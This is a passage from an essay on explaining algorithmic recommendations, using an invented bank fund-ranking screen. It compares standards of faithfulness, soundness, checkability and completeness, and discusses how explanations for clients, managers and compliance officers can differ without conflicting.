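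Disclosing a fact can also make a decision worse. The client might hear about the bank's extra €600 a year, distrust both funds and keep her risky bond. A defender of disclosure can answer that she is entitled to the information even if it doesn't lead to a better result. Barocas and colleagues distinguish this moral reason for explaining a decision from the practical aim of helping people act.

The invented screen does worst by this standard. It omits Fund E, the acceptance points, the bank's earnings and the entry that excluded Fund F, any of which could change the decision.

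### Where the standards disagree

The table applies the standards to three other reasons the bank could display. It assumes that the client really would refuse Fund E.

| Displayed reason | Did it move the system? | Is it a sound case for Fund B? | Can the manager check it? | Does it omit anything important? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fund B ranks above Fund E because the client is more likely to accept it." | Yes | No, it doesn't show that the fund would help her | Partly, by asking the client | Yes, Fund F and the bank's earnings |
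| "The client would refuse Fund E, and Fund B is safer than her bond." | No, the system only added up points | Yes, if these are the only funds available | Yes, by asking her and comparing the products | Yes, Fund F and the bank's earnings |
| "The filter removed Fund F because the client's horizon is 2 years." | Yes | No, the horizon is wrong | Yes, by asking the client | Yes, Fund E and the bank's earnings |

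A bank that used only one standard could therefore approve a screen with a serious fault. For example, a bank that tested only for faithfulness could display the wrong horizon and leave the error uncorrected.

### Different reasons for different readers

Zerilli and colleagues point out that an explanation can be adequate for its intended audience and completely inadequate for others. The client is deciding what to do with her own money, so she mainly needs a sound case for the fund and any facts that could change her mind. The weights in a formula are of little use to her. The relationship manager has to find errors, so she needs facts she can check and an explanation of what determined the ranking.

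A compliance officer may care more about a pattern than about one client, such as managers repeatedly recommending the fund that earns the bank more. To detect this, she needs to see the rejected alternatives for many clients at once. A model validator, the specialist who tests the software, needs the most complete explanation of what caused a recommendation, but doesn't have to decide whether Fund B suits a particular person.

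One objection is that this lets the bank tell several inconsistent stories. The client might hear that Fund B lowers her risk, while the manager reads that she will probably accept it and the compliance file lists diversification as its benefit. All three statements could be true, but the client could reasonably feel deceived if she later saw the manager's screen.

The objection is right about these three statements, but it doesn't rule out giving different people different explanations. Two explanations can differ in detail without conflicting. They conflict if one leads its reader to believe something that the other shows to be false. A client who hears only that Fund B lowers her risk may assume that the bank chose it because it lowers risk the most, but the scores show otherwise. The bank could instead tell her, "Fund B would lower your risk, though Fund E would lower it more. We put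 Fund B first because we thought you were more likely to accept it." This explanation is much shorter than the validator's file but agrees with it.

The bank can look for conflicts by having a compliance officer read the client's letter, the manager's screen and the technical record for the same recommendation, and note anything a reader of one would have to stop believing after reading another. Some reasons may be accurate but embarrassing to tell the client, such as the fact that 30 of Fund B's 70 points came from a guess about the client's answer. If the bank doesn't want the client to know that, it should reconsider the formula as well as the wording.
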